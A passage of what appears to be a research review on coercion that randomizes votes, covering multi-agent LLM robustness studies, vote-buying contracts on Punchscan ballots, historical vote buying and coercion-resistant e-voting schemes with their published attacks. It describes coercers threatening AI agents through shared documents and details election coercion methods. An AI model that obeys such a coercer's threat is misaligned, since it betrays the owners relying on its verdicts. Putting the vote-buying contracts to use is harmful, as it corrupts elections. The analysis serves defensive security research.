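*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring this damage. Its agents answered a question, read some of the other agents' answers, revised their own over two more rounds and then took a majority vote. In each round, every agent had the same probability of giving a random answer, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. On a chess task, 30 teams, each with a different pattern of connections between agents, continued to perform much better than a single agent as this probability rose.

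The researchers also scored each team by averaging its accuracy over all the error rates and dividing by its accuracy without errors. On hard maths problems, their best designs scored about 0.81 with 10 agents and 0.86 with 20. The highest possible score is 0.9, assuming that random answers never help and that a team answering entirely at random solves no problems. The best 20-agent teams therefore lost little accuracy until nearly every answer was random.

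This result probably understates the damage random votes would do to a committee that chooses between two options. Maths problems have many possible answers, so random wrong answers rarely agree, and a few correct ones can win the vote. With two options, every random vote has an even chance of going to the wrong one. The faults also moved from agent to agent between rounds, whereas a coerced agent could stay random throughout.

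The damage from a faulty agent also depends on how the team is organized. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made hard-to-spot mistakes, or inserted mistakes into its messages, by default in 20% of the lines. Performance fell by 23.7% in systems where agents passed work down a line, 10.5% where they all discussed it as equals, and 5.5% where a higher-level agent compared several answers.

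Of the four tasks, performance dropped most in code generation, by 22.6%, followed by maths, by 9.9%. It dropped by 5.4% in judging which of two texts was better, the task most like grading, and by 4.7% in translation. In a few systems, inserted mistakes improved the results.

Huang and colleagues used plausible-looking mistakes, while a coerced agent ignores quality and may pick the right answer by luck. Their results still suggest that an assessor should ask who checks an agent's choice. In the extreme case, a coercer randomizes the one agent that makes the final choice between two shuffled answers, and the system is right half the time, however good the other agents are.

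### Agents that influence each other

The nine-agent calculation treats honest votes as fixed, but agents that communicate can change each other's votes. Computer scientists call a component "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way, including sending false messages. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that follow the rules but make mistakes from adversarial agents that break the rules. A coerced agent falls between the two, because it deliberately disregards its task but does not aim for a wrong answer.

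Each team in the study had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary, which gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence in them. In one test on 100 maths problems, every agent could talk to every other. When agents gave more weight to answers that were claimed with more confidence, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% before the discussion to 50% after it. When each agent scored the others' answers for itself, the strong agents' accuracy fell only to 78%. A coerced agent that confidently defended its random choices might do harm in the same way, but probably less of it, since some of those choices would be right.

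Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report much better resistance in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. Classical methods guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of the members are Byzantine, but their seven-agent teams remained fairly accurate with six supposedly malicious members. On school maths problems, the agents' average accuracy after discussion was between 69% and 87%, depending on who could talk to whom.

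However, the "malicious" members were weaker language models rather than agents trying to do harm. The seven agents averaged 63% to 71% on the maths problems before any discussion, so the weaker ones must often have been right. A random numerical answer would almost never be right, so these results are weak evidence of how many random agents a team could tolerate. The researchers also used only ten questions per task.

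Some teams must agree through discussion instead of voting. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50, where no agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. Each agent started with its own number, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of those starting numbers. Even with no Byzantine agents, groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of sixteen 33.3%.

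The researchers then added one to four disruptive agents to groups of eight honest ones. Even one sharply reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result. The disruptive agents were instructed to prevent agreement and could adapt to what the others did, so an agent that merely named random numbers might do less harm. But the experiment shows that a team can fail by not reaching a decision in time, a harm that the committee calculation leaves out.

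Suspicion may also make valid agreement less likely. In runs with no Byzantine agents, the larger of the two models reached valid agreement 59.1% of the time when the instructions mentioned that such agents might be present, compared with 75.4% when the instructions did not mention them.

### When the counting rule fails

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three different models each read the official hazard codes for nine chemicals ten times. A code went into the final answer if a majority of the models reported it. One model made no errors in 90 runs, another made 7 in 87 and the third made 30 in 90. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 errors.

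The one failure that reached the final answer occurred after a server error removed one model's answer. The rule then required the other two models to agree, but one had missed a code, so the final answer missed it too. Absence can therefore do more harm than the nine-agent calculation suggests if the rule for handling it is strict. These failures also differ from coerced randomness because they were mostly omissions on a few chemicals, and no two models failed in the same run.

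Tunctürk and colleagues point out that the counting step can fail as well. If it fails with probability *v*, and enough agents to spoil the vote fail with probability *f*, the whole system fails with probability

*v* + (1 − *v*)*f*

Adding agents can reduce *f* but not *v*. For the committee of nine honest agents, *f* is 2.0%. If the counting software returned the wrong answer 5% of the time, the committee's accuracy would fall from 98.0% to 93.1%, a slightly larger drop than losing four agents would cause.

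### When agents make the same mistakes

Real AI judges do not make independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight barely improved accuracy.

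Kohli converts the correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *r*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap in a different set of ten judges, equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training shared more errors than different models did on average.

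In a simple model of shared errors in the nine-agent committee, 10% of questions mislead every honest agent. On the rest, each agent is right 8/9 of the time, independently of the others, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. The correlation between two agents' errors is 0.44, close to Kohli's figure.

| Committee | Independent errors | Some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nine honest agents | 98.0% | 89.9% |
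| Four absent | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Four random | 86.9% | 84.9% |
| Four always wrong | 32.8% | 49.9% |

Shared errors lower the honest committee's accuracy by 8 points, but they also mean that randomizing four agents lowers it by only 5 more points instead of 11. On the misleading questions, the committee would be wrong anyway, so random votes cannot lower its accuracy. An assessor who assumed that agents err independently would overestimate both the committee's normal accuracy and the damage from randomization.

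Correlated obedience is more dangerous. Nine copies of one model may all respond to a threat in the same way. Suppose all nine obey on 4/9 of the questions and none obey on the others, so that four agents still obey on average. Even if their errors are independent when they vote honestly, the committee is right only

4/9 × 50% + 5/9 × 98.0% = 76.7%

of the time, compared with 86.9% when exactly four agents obey on every question.

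A fault in text that every agent reads can have a similar effect. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) added stray punctuation and spelling mistakes to maths problems, then took a majority vote among up to 25 answers from the same model. Average accuracy across all conditions rose from 66% with one answer to 77% with 25. But common misspellings from Wikipedia still lowered accuracy by about 8%, regardless of the number of answers. These mistakes made the problems harder to read, and the study did not test instructions to choose at random. But a threat in a shared document could also reach every agent, so adding more agents might not reduce its effect.

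### Harms that are harder to count

Randomization also leaves less evidence than forced abstention. If 1,000 voters are forced to stay home, turnout drops from 10,000 to 9,000, and officials have a reason to investigate. If the same voters cast random ballots, turnout doesn't change. Even if some of them later admit what happened, officials cannot tell which ballots to discard or what the voters would have chosen.

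People who rely on AI agents may have the same difficulty. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, and that the effects of an early bad decision can take many steps to appear. The owner then has to work out which agent was responsible and when it went wrong.

Recent models are only partly able to trace a failure to the mistake that caused it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could read transcripts of failed tasks and find the earliest mistake that caused the failure. On transcripts averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better on steps, at 39%. Each transcript contained a definite mistake that led to a wrong answer. A coerced choice could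 be harder to find, because it may look reasonable or even be correct.

If nobody can identify the coerced choice, people may blame the wrong party. An owner might fault the model's developer for poor accuracy, or replace the agent and leave the coercer free to threaten its successor. Someone who lost a contract or failed an exam because of a random verdict would also have little basis for an appeal.

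Randomization attacks are harder to detect because their effects resemble ordinary unreliability. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that classical methods for handling Byzantine components assume predictable, verifiable behaviour. Language-model agents vary from run to run and their reasoning is hard to inspect, so an unexpected answer is weak evidence of interference.

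An owner who knows the right answers to some questions can still look for a drop in the agent's accuracy. At the 5% significance level and 80% power used in the earlier tests, she needs about 16 checked decisions to distinguish an agent that is right 80% of the time from one that always chooses at random between two answers. If the agent obeys the coercer in 20% of rounds, its accuracy falls to 74%, and she needs about 370 checked decisions. Many owners check far fewer, and a six-point drop could also come from harder questions or a software update.

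An accuracy test can also miss the damage. Rubey and colleagues damaged a model with one of their simulated memory faults and ran it on a full set of tasks. It completed 58% of them, compared with 56% for the undamaged model. But prompt injection attacks on the damaged model succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%.

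## What the attack is worth to the coercer

A coercer who can check how people voted has little use for random votes, because flipping an opponent's vote shifts the lead twice as far as randomizing it. He has a reason to randomize votes when he cannot see them, but he still has to know that the group he targets leans against his candidate.

On some ballots, the coercer can give voters an order that favours his candidate without having to see anyone's vote, so he might look for one before settling for randomization.

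### Tilting a hidden vote

Clark and colleagues studied these orders on Punchscan, whose paper ballot has two layers. The top layer lists the candidates with a symbol, X or Y, beside each name. Two holes in it show another X and Y printed on the bottom layer. The order of each pair of symbols varies at random from ballot to ballot. To vote for Alice, the voter finds the hole that shows the same symbol as the one beside Alice's name and marks it with an ink dauber wide enough to stain both layers. She separates the layers, keeps one as her slip and leaves the other for shredding.

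The top layer shows which symbol stood for Alice and which hole the voter marked, but not which symbol was in that hole. The bottom layer shows which symbol the voter marked, but not which candidate it stood for. If the voter chose freely, an outsider who sees only one layer can only guess how she voted.

A coercer can get around this with what Clark and colleagues call a contract, which sets a payment or a punishment for each slip the voter might bring back. The most effective one came from Kelsey, Regenscheid, Moran and Chaum. In a version that favours Alice, it offers two payments, one slightly larger than the other:

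- The smaller payment is for a bottom layer with the mark on X.
- The larger payment is for a top layer that has Y beside Alice's name and a mark on the left hole.

A voter who only wants the most money will do the following on the four equally likely ballots:

| Symbol beside Alice | Symbol in the left hole | Best-paid choice | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | Mark left, keep the bottom | Alice |
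| X | Y | Mark right, keep the bottom | Alice |
| Y | Y | Mark left, keep the top | Alice |
| Y | X | Mark left, keep the top | Bob |

When X is beside Alice's name, the voter can't get the larger payment, so she marks X and votes for Alice. When Y is beside Alice's name, she takes the larger payment by marking the left hole, which votes for Alice half the time. Alice therefore gets three votes out of four. The coercer can't tell the last two rows apart because they produce the same slip. The contract works because the voter chooses which layer to keep after seeing the ballot, and the payments make her choice depend on symbols the coercer can't see.

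Clark and colleagues proved that no contract does better than this one when there are two candidates. They compared it with two earlier contracts and with forced randomization, in which the voter marks a fixed hole. The last column below, derived from their percentages, gives the average change in Alice's lead when a Bob supporter obeys.

| Contract | Votes for Alice | Change in Alice's lead |
|---|---|---|
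| Forced randomization | 50% | 1.00 |
| Moran and Naor | 54.2% or 62.5% | 1.08 or 1.25 |
| Bohli, Müller-Quade and Röhrich | 62.5% | 1.25 |
| Kelsey and colleagues | 75% | 1.50 |

Moran and Naor's contract has two figures because on three of the four ballots, the voter can earn the payment with a vote for either candidate. The higher figure applies if she then chooses between the candidates with equal probability, and the lower one if she chooses with equal probability among all the ways of earning the payment. Under the contract by Bohli and colleagues, one ballot in four offers no way to earn anything. The coercer therefore can't use this contract as a threat, because that would mean punishing voters who had no way to obey.

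Alice also needs to know less about the voters to use the best contract. Forced randomization helps her only in groups where fewer than half the voters already support her, while the 75% contract helps wherever fewer than three-quarters do.

The attack works even on voters who resent it. Suppose a Bob supporter makes sure that her slip earns one of the payments but votes for Bob whenever she can. She can do so only when Y is beside Alice's name, which happens half the time, so her votes split evenly and the coercer gains as much from her as from forced randomization. Under Moran and Naor's contract, the same voter would support Alice only a quarter of the time. Clark and colleagues calculate that this contract would fail to help Alice unless at least 86% of voters let the payments alone decide their votes.

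### What remains after the repair

A small change in procedure, making the voter choose which layer she will keep before she sees the ballot, defeats every contract that favours a candidate. Suppose she has committed to the top layer. The coercer can still pay for a slip with Y beside Alice's name and a mark on the left hole, but that slip is equally likely to come from a vote for Alice or for Bob. The same is true of every other slip, so he cannot make a vote for Alice more likely by paying for one slip instead of another.

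According to Clark and colleagues, once the designers have closed off the stronger attacks, the coercer's best remaining contract is forced randomization, because the slip still shows which hole the voter marked. They consider this no better for him than paying the voter not to vote.

Punchscan adopted the change, but it relies on poll workers to make voters choose a layer before seeing the ballot. In Clark's experience, poll workers may not follow a procedure exactly if they don't understand its purpose. If a poll worker let voters see the ballot first, the 75% contract would be possible again.

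### What a bought vote costs

A buyer who pays according to the slip also pays people whose votes he has not changed. Clark and colleagues give an example in which 45% of voters will always vote for Alice, 45% will always vote for Bob, and 10% will follow the best contract for €10. Everyone whose slip qualifies claims the money. For every 100 voters, the average number of payments is:

| Voters | Share whose slips qualify | Payments |
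|---|---|---|
| 45 loyal to Alice | 3/4 | 33.75 |
| 45 loyal to Bob | 1/2 | 22.5 |
| 10 who follow the contract | all | 10 |

The buyer pays out €662.50 and gets 7.5 votes for Alice from the ten who follow the contract, or about €88.33 per vote. The contract is therefore profitable only if a vote is worth at least €89 to him. (The published paper prints $82, but its own formula gives the higher figure, which the researchers used in their presentation.)

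Even €89 per vote may be too low, because that figure is calculated as if the attack gained Alice all 7.5 votes. If the ten voters would otherwise have split evenly, she would have had five of their votes anyway, so the attack gains her only 2.5 votes, at a cost of €265 each.

With three candidates, 30% of voters loyal to each and 10% open to payment, the threshold rises to €96. The best contract now produces a vote for the favoured candidate only 56% of the time. From the way Clark and colleagues construct it, its success rate with *L* candidates works out as

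(2*L* − 1) / *L*²

The advantage over a random vote is 25 percentage points with two candidates, 22 with three and 9 with ten. A coercer could avoid this decline by giving each voter a scratch-off card that specifies which layer to keep, but the card would be physical evidence against him.

The same arithmetic shows when randomness is a poor purchase. Suppose the ten voters open to payment would all have voted for Bob, and the buyer offers €10 for one of three things:

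| Demand | Total paid | Change in Alice's lead | Cost per vote of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the left hole | €550 | 10 | €55 |
| Follow the best contract | €662.50 | 15 | about €44 |
| Stay at home | €100 | 10 | €10 |

Half of the 90 loyal voters find their candidate's symbol in the left hole and collect €10 for voting as they always would. Paying people to stay at home is much cheaper if habitual non-voters don't claim the money, because nobody who votes can collect it. If 40 non-voters did claim it, abstention would cost €50 per vote of lead, nearly as much as randomization.

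A coercer who uses threats avoids this expense, because he spends nothing when he leaves a lucky voter unpunished. Randomization therefore suits an employer who can fire people more than it suits a party that can hand out money. It also has an advantage over forced abstention where voting is compulsory, as in the Australian state of Victoria, because a voter who stays home there risks a fine.

### Paying voters to stay at home

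If secrecy makes vote buyers settle for what they can check, the effect should have appeared when countries first adopted secret ballots. Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq (2016), in *An Introduction to Special Issue*, describe how easy it was to check votes before then. British voters announced their choice aloud until 1872. American parties printed their own ballots in different sizes and colours, so party workers could see which one a voter handed in. In 1888, American states began to replace these with the "Australian ballot", a uniform official paper listing all the candidates.

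The best-known evidence comes from *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (Cox and Kousser, 1981), which examined newspaper stories about New York elections. *Voter Participation in Nineteenth Century British Parliamentary Elections* (Coats, 1983) reports that Cox and Kousser sorted reports of rural fraud by whether the fraud would raise or lower turnout. Before the secret ballot, most reports described fraud that raised turnout, such as paying people to vote. Afterwards, most described fraud that lowered it, and a statistical test showed the change was unlikely to be due to chance. Coats also quotes the state's Democratic chairman, who explained in 1900 that nobody could tell how a man voted in the booth, but if he stayed at home, "you know that you have got the worth of your money".

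Economic theory predicts the same change. *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) models a vote buyer for whom paying people to abstain is never the best strategy if he can see their votes. Once votes are secret, he pays lukewarm opponents to stay at home and lukewarm supporters to turn up. In the model, secrecy also increases the share of people who act against their own preferences.

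British evidence supports only part of this. Coats compared the elections of 1868 and 1874, the last before the secret ballot and the first after it, and found that turnout rose after controlling for other factors. That counts against widespread payment for abstention, although other changes between the two elections could have hidden its effect. In *The Secret Ballot and the Market for Votes at 19th-Century British Elections* (2016), Kam studied more than 500 elections and found that candidates moved their spending from buying votes to buying turnout. According to Teorell and colleagues, this meant paying likely supporters to come to the polls, and the price of a bribe fell by half. British candidates also switched to buying something they could observe, in their case attendance, which may partly explain the rise in turnout.

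Teorell and Kuo's *Illicit Tactics as Substitutes* examines fraud in elections to the U.S. House of Representatives from 1860 to 1930. The Australian ballot reduced vote buying and intimidation but increased registration fraud and ballot fraud. Parties could stuff ballot boxes instead of paying opponents to stay home.

Turnout in the United States did fall around this time, but researchers disagree about the cause. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) attributes the fall more to the design of the new ballots than to their secrecy, because turnout in elections for governor fell significantly in states that used an "office bloc" layout, which grouped candidates by office. Guenther, in *Voting Alone*, studied 18 states, found a steep drop even where parties had no incentive to buy votes, and suggests people felt less pressure from their neighbours once voting was private. Aidt and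 Jensen, in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, argue that rising incomes, the growth of cities and better education had already made vote buying uneconomical, and that this helped bring about the secret ballot.

The newspaper reports are open to doubt. The University of Virginia's *Vote buying in nineteenth century US elections* notes that accusations of fraud almost always helped the accuser, and cites two historians who thought most were probably greatly exaggerated. Exaggeration alone would not explain why the kind of fraud reported in New York changed, but reporters may have learned to look for a new abuse. There is fairly good evidence that vote buyers adapt to what they can check, but weaker evidence that they commonly paid for abstention.

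None of these studies describes a market in random votes, and the ballots of the time would hardly have supported one. Everyone in a district received the same official ballot, so a coercer who told a voter to mark the first name was choosing a known candidate. Voters also had no slip to take home as proof.

A buyer can sometimes demand a particular vote even when the ballot is secret. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot* models a broker who promises future bribes only if her candidate's total reaches a set threshold. She needs to know the results of small groups but never sees an individual vote. A coercer can also demand the vote he wants from people who doubt that their ballots are secret. In a 2003 survey in Argentina that Teorell and colleagues cite, 37% of respondents said party workers could find out how a person had voted.

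### Which costs change for AI agents

Nobody appears to have measured what it would cost to randomize the choices of AI agents, so the comparison with elections is an inference. As in elections, the benefit depends on who would otherwise win. If a judge always picks the answer labeled A and the order is shuffled, a contestant wins 50% of comparisons, whether its answers would have won 30% or 60% of honest ones. Only a contestant who expects to lose most honest comparisons therefore has a reason to attack.

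A coercer could reach AI agents with much less effort than voters. He has to approach voters one by one or in small groups, and each of them might report him. With agents, a single message in a shared document could reach hundreds of copies. However, copies of the same model may all refuse, and a single copy that tells its owner about the threat could expose the whole attempt.

The coercer could also choose his targets more precisely. If an agent runs on a publicly available model, he may be able to give his own copy the same question and see how it answers. He could then threaten only the agents likely to oppose him, instead of relying on how a whole district voted last time.

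In the Punchscan example, random votes were expensive because the buyer also paid loyal voters who complied by luck. That expense may almost disappear with judges, because a judge may give thousands of verdicts while a voter marks only one ballot. If the buyer pays only for ten A's in a row, an honest judge with no position bias qualifies about once in 1,024 attempts. Among 90 judges who ignored the offer, the buyer would expect to pay an average of 0.09 for lucky results, compared with 45 of the 90 loyal voters.

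Clark and colleagues point out that a Punchscan voter could report her ballot's serial number instead of meeting the buyer, but she might report the number from somebody else's qualifying slip. A blockchain program would prevent this by paying the address that cast the vote, and the operator would not have to trust the buyer to pay. But the payments would leave a public trail, and an operator who would lose customers if discovered might ask for far more than €10.

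In some systems of agents, a coercer would have no reason to settle for making votes random. *B-Privacy* (2025) warns that weighting votes by the number of tokens or shares creates privacy risks even when individual ballots are hidden. Suppose three delegates hold 50, 30 and 9 tokens, and a proposal receives 59 votes in favour. The yes votes must have come from the delegates with 50 and 9 tokens. A coercer who knows the delegates' holdings can therefore demand a particular vote from any of the three and use the total to check whether that delegate complied.

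## Voting methods that defeat the attack, and their limits

Even after its repair, Punchscan lets a coercer randomize votes, because the voter's slip still shows which hole she marked. To stop him, a voting system has to ensure that nothing he sees is evidence that she obeyed. Cryptographers have found several ways to do this. A voter can give him a fake key, vote again after he leaves, or rearrange her ballot before he sees it.

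### The coercion game in full

The coin-toss game devised by Juels and colleagues is the usual starting point for judging such a system. The coercer has to guess whether his target gave him a fake key and voted as she wished (heads) or gave him her real key and didn't vote (tails). The full rules also let him control some other voters and learn their keys. Before the coin toss, he chooses his target and the vote she wants to cast. He knows how likely each pattern of votes, abstentions and invalid ballots is among the remaining voters, but not what any of them does.

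A real coercer can't choose which candidate a voter prefers. The rule that lets the coercer do so makes the test stricter, because the system must then protect the voter whichever candidate she prefers.

In the ideal election that sets the standard, where he sees only the tally, he receives the target's real key whichever way the coin landed, so the key itself gives him no clue. If the coin landed heads, the count ignores any ballot he casts with it. The scheme's weakness is the difference

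|P(correct guess in the real election) − P(correct guess in the ideal election)|

and the scheme passes if this is negligible. Suppose the tally alone lets him guess correctly 54% of the time. A scheme that raises this to 60% fails, while one that leaves it at 54% passes, even though he still does better than chance.

The game covers orders to vote at random without modelling them separately, because a coercer with a voter's real key can cast a random ballot himself and gains nothing by making her do it. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* uses the same reasoning to leave out orders to cast particular ballots. A coercer who cannot tell a real key from a fake one cannot tell whether his random ballot has replaced the voter's own.

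### Fake credentials

Juels and colleagues also built a scheme, now known as JCJ after their initials, to pass their test. It relies on fake credentials, which are voting keys that look real to a coercer but whose ballots the authorities silently discard.

At registration, each voter privately receives a random string as her credential. The registrar publishes a roll with every voter's name beside an encrypted copy of her credential. To vote, she encrypts her choice and her credential separately and adds proofs that the ballot is valid. She then posts the ballot through an anonymous channel.

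When voting ends, the authorities process the ballots in this order:

1. They discard ballots with faulty proofs.
2. They compare the encrypted credentials in pairs and keep one ballot for each credential.
3. They shuffle and re-encrypt the remaining ballots.
4. They shuffle and re-encrypt the credentials on the roll, and discard every ballot whose credential matches none of them.
5. They decrypt the votes that are left and count them.

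The comparisons use a plaintext equivalence test, which reveals whether two ciphertexts contain the same value but not what the value is.

Suppose an employer demands a voter's credential so that he can cast a vote for a candidate he has drawn by lot. The voter makes up a random string and gives him that instead. His ballot appears on the board, and she posts her own later with her real credential. The board shows no names, so he can't see that she voted. The authorities shuffle the ballots before discarding his, so he can't see that his was discarded. If he comes back, she gives him the same string.

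Anonymous posting defeats forced abstention for the same reason.

The protection holds only if the coercer is absent from registration, cannot obtain records of it later, and corrupts no more than a minority of the counting authorities. The registrar must not leak credentials. The voter must have some time alone while voting is open, keep her real credential hidden, and lie convincingly to the coercer. Counting is also slow, because checking for duplicates means comparing every pair of ballots, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of ballots. For 10,000 ballots, this takes almost 50 million comparisons.

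### Voting again after the coercer leaves

Lueks, Querejeta-Azurmendi and Troncoso (2020) proposed VoteAgain, a system based on deniable re-voting in which the voter doesn't have to lie or store a secret key. She does what the coercer says, then votes again once he has gone. Only her last ballot counts, and he cannot tell whether she cast another one.

Before each vote, the voter logs in to a polling authority, for example with an electronic identity card. The authority gives her a one-time token that contains her voter number and a ballot number, both encrypted. The ballot number rises by one each time, but she can't read it, so a coercer can't use it to find out whether she has voted again. She encrypts her vote, signs it with the token and posts it on the board.

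After voting closes, a tally server shuffles the ballots and decrypts the voter numbers and ballot numbers, but not the votes. It groups the ballots by voter and selects the latest from each. A separate set of trustees then decrypts and counts the selected votes.

The size of a group of ballots could still reveal that a voter had voted again. In the "1009 attack", a coercer makes her cast an unusual number of ballots and then looks for a group of exactly that size. If there is none, the coercer knows she voted again. VoteAgain prevents this by adding dummy ballots.

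Suppose there are two voters, the coercer makes one of them cast two ballots, and the board ends up with four. The groups contain two ballots each if that voter stopped at two, or three and one if she voted again. The server adds two imaginary voters, with one and three ballots in the first case and two each in the second. The coercer sees groups of one, two, two and three either way.

The number of dummies depends only on how many people voted and how many ballots they cast, so it reveals nothing about any one voter. VoteAgain is also fast. Lueks and colleagues estimate that it would filter the ballots for an election with 176,574 voters in less than 14 minutes, while an earlier re-voting scheme would need 1.8 years on one processor core.

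Re-voting defeats a randomization attack by letting the voter replace the coerced ballot. The coercer can check every detail of the coerced ballot, but he learns nothing about the one that counts. This works only if he leaves the voter alone at some point before voting closes and can't take or copy her means of logging in. The polling authority and the tally server must also be honest.

It is debatable which system is easier to attack on a large scale. Lueks and colleagues favour re-voting because a coercer has to watch all his victims until the election closes, whereas with fake credentials he can approach them one at a time throughout registration, which lasts 24 days in Spain. But that advantage depends on remote registration. If voters register in an official booth, the coercer can't watch them, and VoteAgain's reliance on the last few minutes of voting becomes the greater weakness.

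### Letting the voter shuffle the ballot

Paper ballots allow a simpler defence. In one version of Prêt à Voter, the voter tears off the names and shuffles the pieces of her ballot, so the position of her cross is unrelated to how she voted. Küsters and colleagues, who call the set of pieces a multi-ballot, based this version on a more complicated design by Xia and colleagues. Each piece has a box for the cross, and beside it a serial number shared by the whole set and a scratch strip covering an encrypted copy of the candidate's name.

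Outside the booth, a clerk checks that the voter has separated all the pieces and that the scratch strips are intact. The voter then removes the strips, a machine scans the pieces, and she takes copies home. The authorities later shuffle and decrypt the votes.

The scratch strips stop a coercer from telling a voter to choose a piece by its code instead of its position. If she could see the encrypted names in the booth, he could tell her to mark the piece with the lowest code and check her copies afterwards. Shuffling the pieces would not prevent this, because each code stays on its piece. With the codes covered, she can't tell which piece he wants her to mark, so he can't enforce the instruction.

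A series of printers prepares the ballots. Each one re-encrypts the codes and shuffles the pieces before passing them on, so the link between the final codes and the names stays secret as long as one printer is honest. Auditors open a random sample of ballots to check the encryption, then destroy those ballots. The original design by Xia and colleagues needed more complicated cryptography and machines that stored secret keys, and its designers published no security analysis.

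Even a phone call from the booth does not break the simplified system, because the voter can lie about what she is doing, but a photo or video could break it. The system works best with few candidates, since each one needs a separate piece of paper. It also does not stop a coercer from watching the polling station and punishing anyone who goes in.

The three methods make different demands on the voter:

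| | Fake credentials | Re-voting | Multi-ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she needs privacy | At registration and at some time during voting | After the last coercion, before voting closes | In the booth |
| What she has to do | Hide her real credential and lie | Log in and vote again | Shuffle the pieces |
| Does it hide whether she voted? | Yes, if she posts anonymously | Yes, if she posts anonymously and the authorities are honest | No |

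### The leak in JCJ's clean-up step

JCJ had a security proof, but Cortier, Gaudry and Yang found that the step that removes repeated ballots reveals too much (*Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?*, 2024). Anyone watching can see how many ballots share each hidden credential, and therefore how often people voted again.

Cortier and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which supporters of candidate A always vote once and supporters of candidate B always vote twice. The coercer orders one B supporter to abstain. Another 40 people vote for B, so the board has 40 repeated ballots. If she obeys, B gets 40 votes, equal to the number of repeats. If she secretly casts one ballot, B gets 41 votes but there are still 40 repeats, so the coercer knows she disobeyed.

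She could avoid this by voting twice, as B's other supporters do. But the coercer could then target an A supporter, demand her key and use it to cast one vote for B. If the key is real, B gets 41 votes with 40 repeats. If she gave him a fake key and voted once for A, B gets 40 votes with 40 repeats.

Cortier and colleagues call this pattern of voting "very contrived". A weaker connection between re-voting and candidates would still leak some information, for instance if late news made many people switch to the same candidate. The original proof did not cover the problem because each honest voter in its game casts at most one ballot. Cortier and colleagues therefore wrote a new definition that allows for re-voting and fake ballots added by the authorities.

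They also designed a repaired scheme, CHide. The authorities jointly calculate an encrypted mark for each ballot showing whether it should count, without learning the mark. They shuffle the ballots before decrypting the marks, so the public learns only how many ballots were valid and how many were not. The voter's device has to do more work, but this should take only seconds in a modern browser. The authorities' work still grows with the square of the number of ballots. Aranha, Battagliola and Roy have since published an improved version of CHide.

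The leak affects other systems too. Civitas, a system based on JCJ, reveals even more because it divides voters into publicly known blocks to speed up the count. A coercer can see the number of repeated and invalid ballots in his victim's block, where she is hidden among fewer voters.

### Too much trust in VoteAgain's authorities

VoteAgain's original security claims were wrong, as one of its designers, Iñigo Querejeta-Azurmendi, helped to show. Haines, Müller and Querejeta-Azurmendi (2023) found in *Scalable Coercion-Resistant E-Voting under Weaker Trust Assumptions* that a dishonest polling authority could break vote secrecy as well as change the result.

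The authority issues the tokens, so it can vote in anybody's name. To learn how one person voted in a district of 1,000, it can wait until the other 999 have voted and then cast a replacement ballot for each. When the district's result appears, it subtracts its own 999 votes, which leaves that person's vote. Nobody notices the replacements because the system hides re-voting by design, and the authority can choose the replacement votes so that the result looks normal.

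Haines and colleagues found a second attack that uses random votes to identify a voter. The coercer orders her to cast a long series of ballots for randomly chosen candidates, followed by one for his own candidate. With three candidates, there are 531,441 possible series of 12 votes, so hers is almost certainly unique. If the trustees who hold the decryption key are dishonest, they can open the grouped ballots, find her series and see whether she cast another vote after it. The dummy ballots do not protect her, because the trustees can recognise them as blank.

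Both problems have a remedy. A new authority that only keeps track of ballot numbers can replace the polling authority, and voters can also log in to the bulletin board. The tally server can hold part of the trustees' key so that the trustees can't open the grouped ballots without the server. Voters still have to trust the tally server, because it can identify who voted again. A dishonest bulletin board could also accept the coerced ballot and drop the later one, which needs a separate solution.

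### Why last-minute protection needs a shared secret

Re-voting fails if the coercer stays until voting closes. In 2024, Giustolisi and colleagues proposed Loki, a system meant to solve this without giving voters a secret credential in advance. A voter could use any private moment before or after the coercer's visit to counter the coercion.

Loki keeps a public list of encrypted ballots for each voter. Some are the voter's own, and others are "noise" ballots that a voting server adds to hide her activity. When she votes freely, she includes an encrypted list of the positions of her earlier free ballots. When the coercer is present, she gives him a false list, so the server ignores his ballot.

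In April 2026, *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* showed that a coercer can often guess the correct list. Suppose a voter's public record has two ballots and she has voted at most once. Either the first ballot is hers, the second is, or neither is, so the coercer can try all three possibilities by casting three ballots.

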